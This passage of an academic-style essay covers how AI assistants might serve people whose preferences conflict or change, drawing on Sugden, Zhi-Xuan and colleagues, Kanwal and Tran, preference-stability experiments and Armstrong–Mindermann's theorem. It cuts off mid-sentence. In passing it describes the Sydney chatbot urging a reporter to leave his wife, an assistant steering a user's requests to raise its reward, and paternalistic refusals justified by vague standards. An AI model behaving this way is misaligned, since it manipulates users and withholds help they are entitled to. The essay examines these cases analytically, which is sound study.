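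An AI can follow the compromise her parts have reached so far. Suppose she asks it to help her be more productive at work. She would probably get more done if she stopped caring about friends, family, sport and art, so an AI that takes the request literally might lead her to stop caring about them, which would go against most of what she values.

An AI can instead try to serve the separate parts of a person. Suppose a woman asks for a nice holiday destination for herself and her partner. The AI simulates years of her inner dialogue, concludes that she stays with him only because she fears being alone, and books somewhere horrible to make them break up. Part of her may want this, but the AI hasn't given her the nice holiday she asked for.

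Alternatively, the AI can learn a model of the whole person and let her parts negotiate with more time and computing power than she has. The result may depend on which values are easiest to compute. *The self-unalignment problem* also cites a theorem by Andrew Critch about policies that can't be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off. Over time, such a policy must favour the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine will observe. A part of someone that is far too optimistic about social events would gradually lose influence, even though predicting them badly doesn't make her enjoyment of them matter less.

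The post also discusses Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that declared its love to a *New York Times* reporter and urged him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he arguably also wanted a shocking story, which the conversation gave him. Unless designers say how a system should handle such conflicts, almost anything it does will count as serving something the user wants.

### Three rules for Alice's assistant

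Suppose the assistant has three options when Alice asks for fast food, and that it has somehow put her two selves on one scale.

| Option | Value to planning self | Value to tempted self |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | 4 | 0 |
| order a chicken sandwich | 3 | 4 |
| order a burger | 0 | 10 |

If the assistant weights the two selves, it orders the burger when the planning self's weight is below 2/3, orders the sandwich when that weight is between 2/3 and 4/5, and refuses when it is above 4/5. If the tempted self's numbers are twice as large as they should be, the correct thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3. The weights depend on how the assistant counts selves. If it counts the two selves equally, it orders the burger. If it weights them by waking hours, and Alice has 15 calm hours for every hour of craving, the planning self's weight is 15/16 and the assistant refuses.

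Favouring the present self, as Pettigrew does, doesn't help here. An assistant that favoured whichever Alice was speaking would side with her planning self in the morning and her tempted self at night, which is close to obeying her latest request. The assistant needs to give each self a weight that stays the same all day.

Bargaining avoids the need for a common scale, because each self compares an option only with the fallback, which is what she would get without a deal. Suppose the fallback is that Alice gives up on the assistant and eats crisps from the cupboard, which is worth 1 to each self. The planning self rejects the burger, the tempted self rejects refusal, and both accept the sandwich. Multiplying all of either self's numbers by three would not change these choices. But whoever sets the fallback largely decides the outcome. If Alice can order the burger on her phone, her tempted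 self has no reason to accept anything else. Her planning self has no reason to give way if the assistant controls the only way to order and refuses unless both selves agree.

A veto requires even less information, because the assistant only has to know how each self ranks the options. If each self can veto her worst option, the planning self rules out the burger, the other self rules out the refusal, and the sandwich remains. But if someone adds a family-size pizza that the planning self likes even less than the burger, she vetoes the pizza instead, and the burger remains an option. Unlimited vetoes would prevent this, but they could also eliminate every option.

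With these numbers, the assistant has good reason to offer the sandwich, since both selves find it acceptable and the assistant doesn't have to guess whose wishes are stronger. It could also look for a fair way to divide the nights, such as a burger every Friday and none on other days. If Alice rejects every compromise, the assistant can decide only by choosing how to weight the two selves or what fallback to use, and the view doesn't determine either choice.

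The assistant has less reason to refuse Alice than the wife in Parfit's example has to refuse the count, even though both received similar instructions. Alice at night shares almost all her memories and values with Alice in the morning, so she has a much better claim to release the assistant than the older count had to release his wife. The wife's promise also protected the peasants, whereas the diet mainly concerns Alice. If she has calmly lost interest in the diet a year from now, her claim will be even stronger, and the assistant should stop refusing.

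## The views that preference satisfaction is the wrong target

If Alice rejects every compromise between her two selves, her assistant can act only after someone chooses the weights or the fallback. Some critics think the designers had already made a mistake by giving the assistant the job of satisfying her preferences, because there may be nothing definite to satisfy where those preferences conflict.

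The economist Robert Sugden, who helped develop the objection to the inner rational agent, would look at people's opportunities instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have an assistant follow role-specific standards that the people it affects could agree to. Neither proposal involves searching for Alice's true ranking, but they lead to very different assistants.

### More opportunity, whatever she wants

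Sugden developed his view in a series of articles and in the book *The Community of Advantage* (2018). In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he argues that context affects both what people choose and what they think matters in life. Someone who picks cake in one setting and fruit in another may have cared about different things in each. If asked what she really cares about, she may then give an answer that also depends on the setting.

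Sugden's standard for public policy therefore doesn't require coherent preferences. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* explains that, by his opportunity criterion, a person does well if she can get what she wants each time she has to choose. A menu that contains everything on another menu and something more is better for her, even if her choices from the two menus contradict each other.

Gul and Pesendorfer's model gives a different answer. The woman who chooses a vegetarian restaurant to avoid craving a hamburger prefers the shorter menu.

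Sugden defends his criterion with the example of a 30-year-old choosing a pension plan. She doesn't know whether she will want to go on a world cruise, pay for care or leave her money to stray dogs. But she can see that a larger pension is in her interest, because it will buy more of whatever she turns out to want. A financial adviser can tell her this without having a view about how she should live.

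He addresses citizens who are deciding what they want from markets and governments, rather than an observer who judges how well their lives are going. His approach is therefore contractarian, meaning that he justifies an arrangement by showing each person why she could accept it.

### The responsible person

A larger pension does not obviously benefit someone who expects to waste it. Sugden responds with an ideal he calls the responsible agent, a person who regards whatever preferences she will act on later as her own, even if she does not know what they will be or would choose different ones now. She leaves later decisions to her future self.

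For Sugden, autonomy is a person's sense of being in control of her actions. She can deliberate when the time comes instead of acting on impulse, or cultivate better tastes before then. Unlike Frankfurt, Sugden doesn't require her to have a second-order desire that approves of what she does.

*Paternalism and entrepreneurship* gives an example from Sugden's own weekends. On Friday he plans to spend a sunny Saturday cleaning the patio and weeding. On Saturday he feels the warmth and drives to the beach, where he wants a crab sandwich. The café still has some because the owner saw the forecast and bought extra crab for people who would come on impulse. She catered to a wish that he didn't yet have and that conflicted with his plan, and he is glad she did.

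The same article describes a small model, the wine economy, that Sugden built with Ben McQuillin. There are two periods and two goods, wine (w) and money (m), which stands for everything else. Every consumer has the same tastes and starts with one unit of each good to spread over both periods. Her enjoyment of a period is

first-period tastes: 0.75 ln(m) + 0.25 ln(w)

second-period tastes: 0.25 ln(m) + 0.75 ln(w)

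where ln is the natural logarithm. In the first period, she gives both periods equal weight and assumes that her tastes won't change. She therefore plans to consume half a unit of each good in each period. When her taste for wine grows, everyone else's does too, so the price of wine rises from 1/3 to 3 and nobody ends up with more of it.

Now suppose that some traders foresee the change. They buy wine in the first period to sell in the second, and competition between them brings the two prices together. One can work out that the price settles at 1, with these results for each consumer:

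| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Without traders | 0.5 money, 0.5 wine | 0.5 money, 0.5 wine |
| With traders | 0.75 money, 0.25 wine | 0.25 money, 0.75 wine |

The traders raise her enjoyment in each period from −0.69 to −0.56, judged by the tastes she has at the time. (The numbers are negative because they are logarithms of fractions.) But they lower the average over both periods from −0.69 to −0.84, judged by her first-period tastes, so her planning self would have preferred the traders to stay away.

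Sugden favors the self who consumes. He defines the continuing person as the combination of her acting selves at all times, and he values markets because they serve each of those selves when that self acts. This avoids Pettigrew's problem of how to weigh one self against another, because each self makes the decisions for her own time.

The solution works well for wine, where each self drinks her own glass, but less well when one self enjoys the meal and another gets the heart disease. Sugden (2007), in *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, accepts this kind of consequence, giving positive value to the opportunity to take a series of individually reasonable steps even if together they leave the person unambiguously worse off.

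Sugden takes a similar view of money pumps. *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden 2004) models an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers whose preferences may be incoherent. In equilibrium the economy satisfies his criterion, and he suggests that money pumps are benign overall when traders compete. That condition doesn't hold in the example of the dean who collected $60 from the professor, because the dean had no competitors.

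### People who want to restrict themselves

In the 2007 article, Sugden gives no value to opportunities to constrain oneself. Someone who throws away her nuts to stop herself from eating them doesn't behave like the responsible agent. Schubert (2015), in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, objects that a person who rejects every form of self-constraint is not a convincing role model. He would assess institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences.

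Sugden replies that learning new tastes is usually a secondary concern. Most people doing their weekly shopping would choose a well-stocked supermarket over a shop that sells only products they have never tried. People who want to quit alcohol or nicotine are more likely to think about their liver or lungs than about preserving their chances to learn.

He also points out that a market cannot be relied on to keep people to their plans. If someone pays for a lock on her fridge, a competitor will sell her the key when she changes her mind. The lock will hold only if someone forbids that sale, even though both buyer and seller want it. For Sugden, the public policy question is whether her earlier wish is a good enough reason to forbid it.

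Sugden accepts that some people want outside help against passing impulses to consume addictive products, and that the criterion may need amending for them. But he regards these cases as exceptional, and thinks people far more often choose inconsistently without wanting anyone to stop them. In his later reply to critics, he admits that his book may have been too casual in doubting that people often acknowledge problems of self-control.

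That admission matters because the argument depends on how common such people are. The Christmas clubs were popular for years, which suggests that such people are not very rare, at least where saving is concerned.

Other critics think that the opportunity criterion leaves out part of what people need. *Taking psychology seriously* draws on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, and calls the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. The economists Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo similarly argue that people value a sense of competence and autonomy for its own sake. They give the example of a hypermarket opening in a small German town. In Sugden's version, each resident might wish to stay away because she fears what the shop will do to her preferences, but be unable to resist its range and prices. He concedes that he says little about such a case in his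 book.

### An assistant that keeps the choice open

Sugden writes about public policy, so applying his view to an AI takes some extrapolation. An assistant built on his view would show Alice what she could have and obey her current request without asking for her reasons. It would also accept requests for things it hadn't listed, since Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, argues that a fixed list of options leaves out the open-ended side of opportunity.

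The assistant could still offer Alice a restriction, provided that she could lift it. Suppose she asks it to refuse her requests for fast food, and it agrees on condition that she can cancel the rule with twenty minutes' notice. If twenty minutes is long enough to count as "later", as the walk to the pantry may have been for Thaler's guests, a craving will already have much less influence on her when she considers cancelling. If she has changed her mind for good, she only has to wait twenty minutes.

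Strictly, even this short delay means that she can't have the burger when she wants it. The delay is easier to defend if she can use another app in the meantime, because Sugden's criterion concerns all her opportunities together. One assistant that refuses to order burgers takes away no more than a restaurant that doesn't serve them. An assistant that controlled all her spending and couldn't be dismissed would take away more.

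Offering more options might also overwhelm her. Iyengar and Lepper found that shoppers who could taste 24 jams were less motivated to buy than those who could taste six. Sugden notes that later research did not replicate the result, and that Wal-Mart and Amazon have done very well by offering enormous ranges of products.

### Preferences as the result of reasons

Like Sugden, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have ready-made preference rankings. But they argue that an assistant still needs to understand the reasons and values behind a request, because people construct their preferences from them.

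Concepts such as health, beauty and honesty carry more information than a bare ranking, because they both describe and evaluate an option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the values against each other if she can, and then decides.

Suppose Alice gives a burger 9 for taste and 2 for health, and a salad 5 for taste and 8 for health. On a weekday she gives taste a weight of 0.4 and health 0.6:

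burger: 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8

salad: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8

On her birthday she gives taste a weight of 0.8 and health 0.2, and the burger wins 7.6 to 5.6. An assistant that recorded only her choices would register a reversal. It would have to understand her reasons to recognize that she judges both dishes exactly as before and gives taste more weight because it is her birthday.

Sometimes a person can't decide how much weight to give each of her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democratic country where she is at severe risk of poverty or move to one with material security but no political freedom. She may have no ranking of the two options, and an assistant that has to score both will supply one for her.

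They don't reject reward functions altogether. For buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade quality against cost, and a single score can represent those trade-offs well enough. The difficulties come with a general assistant that works with someone for years in every part of her life.

One of these difficulties is that the assistant can have an incentive to change what Alice asks for. Suppose it tries to maximise its total reward over all contexts, and gets 10 for an evening when she asks for fast food and receives it, but only 6 for an evening when it helps her with her diet. It can gain 4 by encouraging her to ask for fast food instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant no preference between contexts, so that it does its best in whichever one the user has chosen. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

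### Drift, deliberate change and transformation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between changes of mind in a single user that a better preference model could handle and those it couldn't. When someone learns a fact or reflects on what she wants, the assistant can aim at her informed preferences, much as in the ideal-adviser view. They accept this as a partial solution.

It does not help when her values themselves change. They may drift without her noticing, she may change them deliberately, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it more, or an experience may transform her. The later preferences are then neither better informed nor more rational than the earlier ones. People's preferences also adapt to their circumstances, including oppressive or addictive ones, and an assistant that served the adapted preferences could help keep people in those circumstances.

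Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider several ways to keep preferences as the target, and find problems with each. If the assistant serves whatever a user wants now, it may shift her wants in undesirable ways. To prevent this, designers would have to say which changes are legitimate, and they can't determine that from her preferences. If the assistant averages over her past, present and future selves, it needs to decide how much weight to give each. Averaging also overlooks what makes her one person with a life to lead, rather than a series of moments.

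They therefore change the question. Instead of asking which preference to satisfy, designers should ask what a good assistant would do for someone whose preferences are changing. They suggest four parts of an answer:

- A good assistant knows that it may be wrong about what someone wants, and doesn't assume that her wishes in one context carry over to another.
- When a choice is hard, it helps her to make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best.
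- It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests. It lets those values change in acceptable ways, including by drift, and neither manipulates nor restricts them.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

These standards give fairly sensible results for the three kinds of change. If someone is teaching herself to like opera, her assistant should give her opera, even though she still enjoys pop more. If her interest in opera later fades, the assistant should not try to revive it or make it fade faster. If she is deciding whether to have a child, the assistant should tell her what it can about life with and without one and leave the decision to her.

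### Who sets the standards

Developers already publish rules for their assistants, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people with a stake in a system to negotiate these standards, rather than leave them to developers alone. The standards will need to differ by role. A self-driving car must follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant should avoid harmful language.

If people can't actually agree on rules, designers could use rules that those people would hypothetically agree to. When a system hardly affects anyone but its user, each person can have an assistant with her own rules, so agreement matters little. Disagreement is more dangerous when one person's system can seriously harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties would then at least negotiate minimal safety standards, but can't guarantee it.

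Alice's diet is one of the cases that hardly affect others. Society might set some limits, such as a ban on assistants that manipulate their users, and let her choose between a strict assistant and an easygoing one. But she would be using her own preferences to choose the standard, and she might choose differently at breakfast than at midnight.

### Governing how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to formalize limits on influence. They start from three claims about preferences. Preferences come in several layers, from momentary wants to practical goals, identity and lasting values. All the layers change over time, and interaction, including with AI, helps create them.

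Their model therefore treats a person's preferences as part of the situation that the AI acts on. At time t there is a state of the world x, the person's preferences θ and her beliefs b. The AI takes an action a within an interaction design m, which covers such things as how it frames options. These together determine the probabilities of what comes next:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

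The AI tries to improve the person's estimated well-being over the whole period, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences.

- Inner coherence limits how much conflict may build up between her layers of preference.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much she may regret the course of events when she looks back from the end of the period.
- Bounded influence limits how far the AI may shift her preferences from where they would otherwise have gone.
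- Epistemic integrity forbids the AI to worsen factual errors that shape her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the AI to keep more of her options open the less sure it is of what she wants.

The last constraint resembles Sugden's criterion, but it applies most strongly when the AI is unsure.

Bounded influence has the most developed mathematics. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The AI must satisfy

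Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B is the total budget for influence and δ the limit at any one time. Suppose a music assistant raises someone's liking for jazz by 2 points in the first week, and it stays there. The sum grows by 2 every week, so a budget of 20 is gone after ten weeks, even if she is delighted with her new taste. A much larger enthusiasm that lasted a fortnight might cost less.

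Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but the rule as written limits the size of the gap. It therefore allows a sudden jump to the limit but forbids a slow change that eventually passes it. To control speed, the rule would have to compare the gap at each step with the gap at the step before.

Reflective endorsement depends on when the person judges the outcome. Alice may be pleased with her burger at midnight but no longer pleased with it by breakfast. The AI may also have shaped the person she is by then, in which case her approval is weak evidence that it treated her well.

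Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch and leave the measures, limits and baseline for others to work out. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable if she is already addicted, because protecting her from influence would protect the addiction. They also suggest tighter requirements for systems with more influence, so a persistent, personalised companion would need much stricter limits than an app someone uses once. Their AI still pursues an estimate of well-being that includes the satisfaction of preferences, so their proposal constrains the preferentist approach more than it replaces it.

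Full-stack alignment and bidirectional alignment are similar recent proposals. As Kanwal and Tran describe it, full-stack alignment would represent values in rich terms such as norms, roles and obligations, and keep them consistent from the technical system up to the institutions around it. Work on bidirectional alignment, including a 2025 position paper by Shen and colleagues, studies how people and AI systems adapt to each other. Kanwal and Tran criticize both as still largely descriptive. A designer who accepted full-stack alignment would know what coherence should look like, but not how to train a system to achieve it.

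### What a preferentist can reply

Supporters of preference satisfaction can answer that both alternatives ultimately rely on preferences. Opportunities are valuable because people want some of the things they make possible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related objection to Sugden, arguing that the kind of life people are able to have matters most. Sugden replies that this is an outside observer's question, whereas he is advising citizens about their own interests.

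His reply works for pensions, because money can buy almost anything. It is less convincing for an assistant that can show Alice only three of the thousand restaurants near her. Two different shortlists of three each include a restaurant the other lacks, so the rule that a longer menu is better can't choose between them. It makes sense to show her places she is likely to want, so the assistant has to predict her preferences, though it may not need a complete or consistent ranking of them.

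The preferentist can make the same argument about standards. Whether people could agree to a rule depends largely on what they want from it. If the agreement is only hypothetical, designers have to predict what people would accept, which looks a lot like predicting their preferences on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that people would have to justify a standard to each other with reasons, and that merely wanting it is not a reason. They also expect people to agree on a few rules more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. This seems right, but a preferentist could agree and say that people have preferences about rules too.

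The more practical complaint is that the standards are vague. Under them, a good assistant respects Alice's autonomy but also puts her values ahead of her requests. It allows her values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but nearly all the disagreement is about which changes are acceptable. Two careful teams could follow the same four suggestions and build assistants that treat her in opposite ways.

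Vague standards also leave room for paternalism. If most people disapprove of fast food, an assistant could refuse it to someone who has never wanted a diet, and claim to be respecting her deeper values. Sugden's useful test for such cases is that an arrangement that corrects people's errors is acceptable to them only if they acknowledge the errors. Most people will admit that they don't read the small print of their insurance, so they can welcome a regulator who makes the important clauses stand out. Sunstein defends fuel-economy rules on the grounds that car buyers give too little attention to running costs, but Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves believe this.

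### Two verdicts on Alice's order

Sugden's simple criterion implies that the assistant should order the fast food, because Alice wants it now and he gives no value to the kind of self-constraint she attempted with her first instruction. But she passes his test for corrections, because she told the assistant in advance that she expected to make a mistake, so her case is one of the exceptions he concedes. If the assistant refuses but lets her cancel the refusal at short notice, that seems to fit his view better than ignoring her first instruction or enforcing it absolutely.

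Micah Carroll, one of Zhi-Xuan's co-authors, also co-wrote the paper that introduced Alice. Under the standards Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, the assistant should consider Alice's reasons. If she still values her health and is only hungry, it has grounds to remind her of the plan and perhaps to refuse. If she has stopped caring about the diet, it should let her go, even if she drifted away from it without deciding to.

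| Why Alice asks for fast food | Sugden's simple criterion | Role standards |
|---|---|---|
| She has a craving | order | remind her, perhaps refuse |
| Her doctor has ended the diet | order | order |
| She has gradually lost interest in the diet | order | order, if the assistant recognises the change |

An assistant that follows the role standards needs to know which row it is in. If it mistakes lost interest for a craving, it will keep Alice to a diet she no longer cares about. An assistant that follows Sugden doesn't need to know the row, but its obedience may leave her without help on the nights she had asked it to help with.

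## Whether a stable preference exists and can be read from behaviour

An assistant can tell whether Alice has a craving or has changed her mind only by comparing her request with an earlier preference. That preference must have been stable enough to count as hers, and her behaviour must show what it was. Researchers dispute both whether people have such stable preferences and whether behaviour reveals them. Experiments with people bear mainly on the first question, while the strongest results on the second are mathematical.

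### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. Each patient's profile listed eight facts, such as the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions about two days apart. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the facts in a new order and the patients' positions shuffled to make people less likely to remember their earlier answers.

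Some of the repeated pairs were much easier than others. In one, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but B had the advantage on the other seven facts. For example, B had waited seven years instead of one, and had two children and no convictions. In the hardest pairs, each patient had the advantage on four facts.

Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These 404 departed from their own more frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on the hard pairs. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their more frequent answer about 34% to 38% of the time if they saw a pair six to ten times. People were therefore close to perfectly consistent on the easier pairs, while on the pair with the most departures, their rate was a little over half that of a coin-tosser.

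Keswani and colleagues also tested whether people changed how they weighed the facts. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then had the models from two sessions predict her choices on 10,000 random pairs. They measured how far the two models agreed by

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Scores were lower for sessions further apart in time, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

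Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants near the median on each of the two measures. On both measures, 147 people were in the more stable half and 153 were in the less stable half. Neural networks that were each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable people. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, but GPT-2 did worse than the individual networks for every group. The individual networks also tended to get worse at predicting the less stable people as time passed after training.

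### Changed judgement or noise

An AI should presumably follow a person's new choice if she has reconsidered, but ignore a slip she made because she was tired. Keswani and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by looking at how the model fitted to each person's answers changed. People whose answers were stable relied increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them. Another group often changed their answers but kept weighing many facts in much the same way. People whose answers and models were both unstable kept changing how much weight they gave each fact.

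These patterns narrow down the possible explanations but do not identify the right one. Someone who relies increasingly on one fact may have discovered what she cares about, or she may be saving effort in her fourth session. The AI should follow her choices in the first case and perhaps not in the second, but those choices could be identical. Keswani and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and regard it as a basic limit of learning from choices alone.

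Noise may explain more of their results than they allow. They argue that the changes are not just random, because people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. But the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same pattern for someone whose preferences never change. If the better patient leads by 2.75 units of reward, then under the formula, she chooses the other one 6% of the time. If the lead is only 1.39, she does so 20% of the time. Noisy answers would also make the fitted models differ from session to session and raise the prediction error, because random variation can't be predicted.

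Constant noise explains the effects of time less well. It would reduce agreement between neighbouring sessions as much as between distant ones, and it would not make a trained network get worse. So some people's judgements probably drifted, unless they became more careless. The drift seems to have been small over a study that lasted two weeks at most.

The design allows a more direct test, because people saw each repeated pair twice within a session. They are unlikely to have changed their moral views in a few minutes, so disagreement within a session is mostly noise. Suppose a person's answers disagree 15% of the time within a session. Noise is enough to explain a 15% rate between sessions too, but a 30% rate would mean that something else has changed. The stability measure that Keswani and colleagues used combines the two kinds of repeat, so it can't show whether disagreement is higher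 between sessions.

Even a clear difference would not show whether the change was a good one. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask people why they changed their answer when they did so. "I missed the rejection risk last time" and "I no longer think a criminal record should count" are reasons to follow the new answer, but "I was in a hurry" is not.

### Found or built

The question in the kidney study took the same form every time. People can answer one form of question consistently and still contradict themselves when the form changes, like the students who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, took such reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of reporting existing ones. He asked in what sense preferences exist if two equally good methods of measuring them give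 different orderings.

Simon (2008) describes a large literature that builds on this idea, according to which people are often unsure what they prefer and change their preferences while deciding. Some researchers think people construct their preferences, whereas earlier theories treated preferences as already there to be discovered.

Stable answers don't refute this thesis, because someone who weighs the same facts in the same way can construct the same answer each time. The kidney study does count against the extreme version, on which nothing in the person constrains her answer. Participants had probably never ranked these imaginary patients before, yet on the easier pairs they nearly always constructed the same ranking.

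When someone's constructed answers conflict, an AI has something to aim for if she regards the conflict as a mistake and knows how to correct it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people treat conflicts this way, using axioms, the basic conditions that coherent preferences have to meet. They gave people an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then made lottery choices that could violate those axioms, and they could reconsider when a conflict arose.

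The independence axiom shows what such a conflict looks like. Suppose someone makes these two choices:

- $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $45;
- a 20% chance of $45 over a 25% chance of $30.

The second pair offers the same options as the first, except that she has only a one-in-four chance of getting to play and otherwise wins nothing, so an 80% chance of winning becomes 20%. The independence principle requires her to prefer the same option in both pairs. If she accepts that principle and then sees her two choices together, she can change one of them, give up the principle, or leave the conflict unresolved.

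Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their lottery choices to fit. In an earlier version of the study, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) reported that a majority did so and concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* uses the same test, counting a violation as a mistake if the person revises her lottery choices to comply with the axiom.

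This is good evidence that many people care about being consistent, at least with lotteries, but weaker evidence that they had a consistent preference all along. The person with the $30 can satisfy independence by taking the risk both times or playing safe both times. The axiom doesn't determine which she should do, so she has to decide on the spot, and her revised preference may be as newly constructed as the two it replaces.

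The procedure might also push people towards agreeing with the axioms. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) places it among methods that involve some "education" or "preaching", because participants learn the logic of an axiom before they see their own violations. Many violations persisted in earlier studies that gave people arguments for the axioms. Some violations may be deliberate. Someone might take the certain $30 because she would hate to gamble and lose, but not mind losing a gamble when she was likely to win nothing anyway.

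Researchers could test whether a stable preference lies behind conflicting answers by bringing the same people back weeks later. Half would start by pricing the options and half by choosing between them, and everyone would then see where their answers conflicted and revise them. If a person's revised answers last, and are the same whichever method came first, an AI can reasonably treat them as that person's preferences. If they depend on the starting point, there is no single preference for the AI to find, however well it measures. The results are likely to vary with the subject. Revised answers should be stable when people all want to pay less for the same electricity, but may not be when they are choosing between unfamiliar careers.

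### Three explanations of one habit

Suppose that a person does have a definite preference. To infer it from her behaviour, an observer also needs to know how the one leads to the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, which is a complete list of what she does in every situation:

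p(R) = π

The planner includes all her skill, biases and weaknesses. The observer sees only π and has to split it into p and R.

Take a guest who throws the nuts away whenever someone puts a bowl in front of her. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for throwing the nuts away | Reward for eating them | How she chooses | What a helpful AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward | keep nuts away from her |
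| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward | serve her nuts |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | throws them away regardless of reward | anything at all |

The anti-rational guest wants the nuts and always does the opposite of what would satisfy her. The guest with a fixed habit doesn't care either way. All three behave identically at every party, so watching more parties won't help tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the guest's whole policy and so can predict everything she will ever do.

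Their first theorem covers every reward function R, not only these. For any policy and any R, some planner produces that policy from R. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the policy anyway. They compare the result to David Hume's claim that factual statements alone never imply what ought to be the case.

Hedging offers limited protection. Suppose rewards can range from −1 to 1 and the AI must either serve the nuts or remove them. Its worst possible loss is 2, which occurs if it picks an option worth −1 when the other was worth 1. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss in that situation to 1. According to a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, an AI that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee an expected loss below half the worst possible loss.

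### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the anti-rational guest. Most people would dismiss her at once, and a natural justification is that scientists prefer simple explanations and hers seems needlessly strange.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument has three steps.

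1. Every explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and applying one to the other gives the person's policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. The fixed habit needs only that program, plus a line that sets every reward to zero. It is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. The same is true of the rational guest in the table, whose reward function just gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and of her anti-rational twin.
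3. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite. Define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves her behaviour unchanged. The reversal takes only a few characters of code, so the opposite is almost exactly as simple.

The third step has an ordinary counterpart in engineering, where engineers often have a machine minimise a cost function instead of maximising a reward function. The same formula describes a rational guest who minimises a cost and an irrational guest who gets as little as possible of what she wants. It doesn't show whether the number measures something good or bad for her.

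A sensible explanation would treat some of a person's actions as mistakes and record how large each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann expect such an explanation to be more complex than the fixed-habit explanation. If so, a preference for simplicity favours the fixed habit, perhaps strongly. In the usual version of this preference, each extra bit in the program that encodes an explanation halves its probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

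They offer this last claim as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. One is that human biases are detailed. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such differences. Another argument is that philosophers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. This is suggestive, but a short rule might still be found. Even then, the problem with reversed explanations would remain, since it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

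The theorem also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to give the sensible explanation the shortest code of all. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the three explanations in the table, but others that divide the complexity more evenly would still qualify.

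### When the observer knows how she discounts

Knowing how a person's mind works may not remove the trouble. Skalse and Abate, who described the gym-goer, study an observer who knows that a person discounts hyperbolically, how steeply she does so, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute. He also knows how noisy her choices are and has unlimited data, so he knows the exact probability of each thing she might do.

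The noise helps him infer how much better one option seems to her than another. Her behaviour depends only on these differences, so it stays the same if every option in a situation seems better to her by the same amount. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated people, a reward function fits all the behaviour exactly when it differs from the true one only in this way.

For someone with a constant discount rate, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the AI plans with the same rate. It is not harmless if the AI wants to work out what a hyperbolic discounter would do without her bias. Suppose a cousin is in town, and someone has to choose between dinner with him tonight and a weekend with him in three weeks. She discounts with k = 1 per week, so the weekend counts for a quarter of its full value. She chooses the weekend 73% of the time, which in the Boltzmann model with β = 1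 means that it seems better to her by 1 unit. Two explanations fit:

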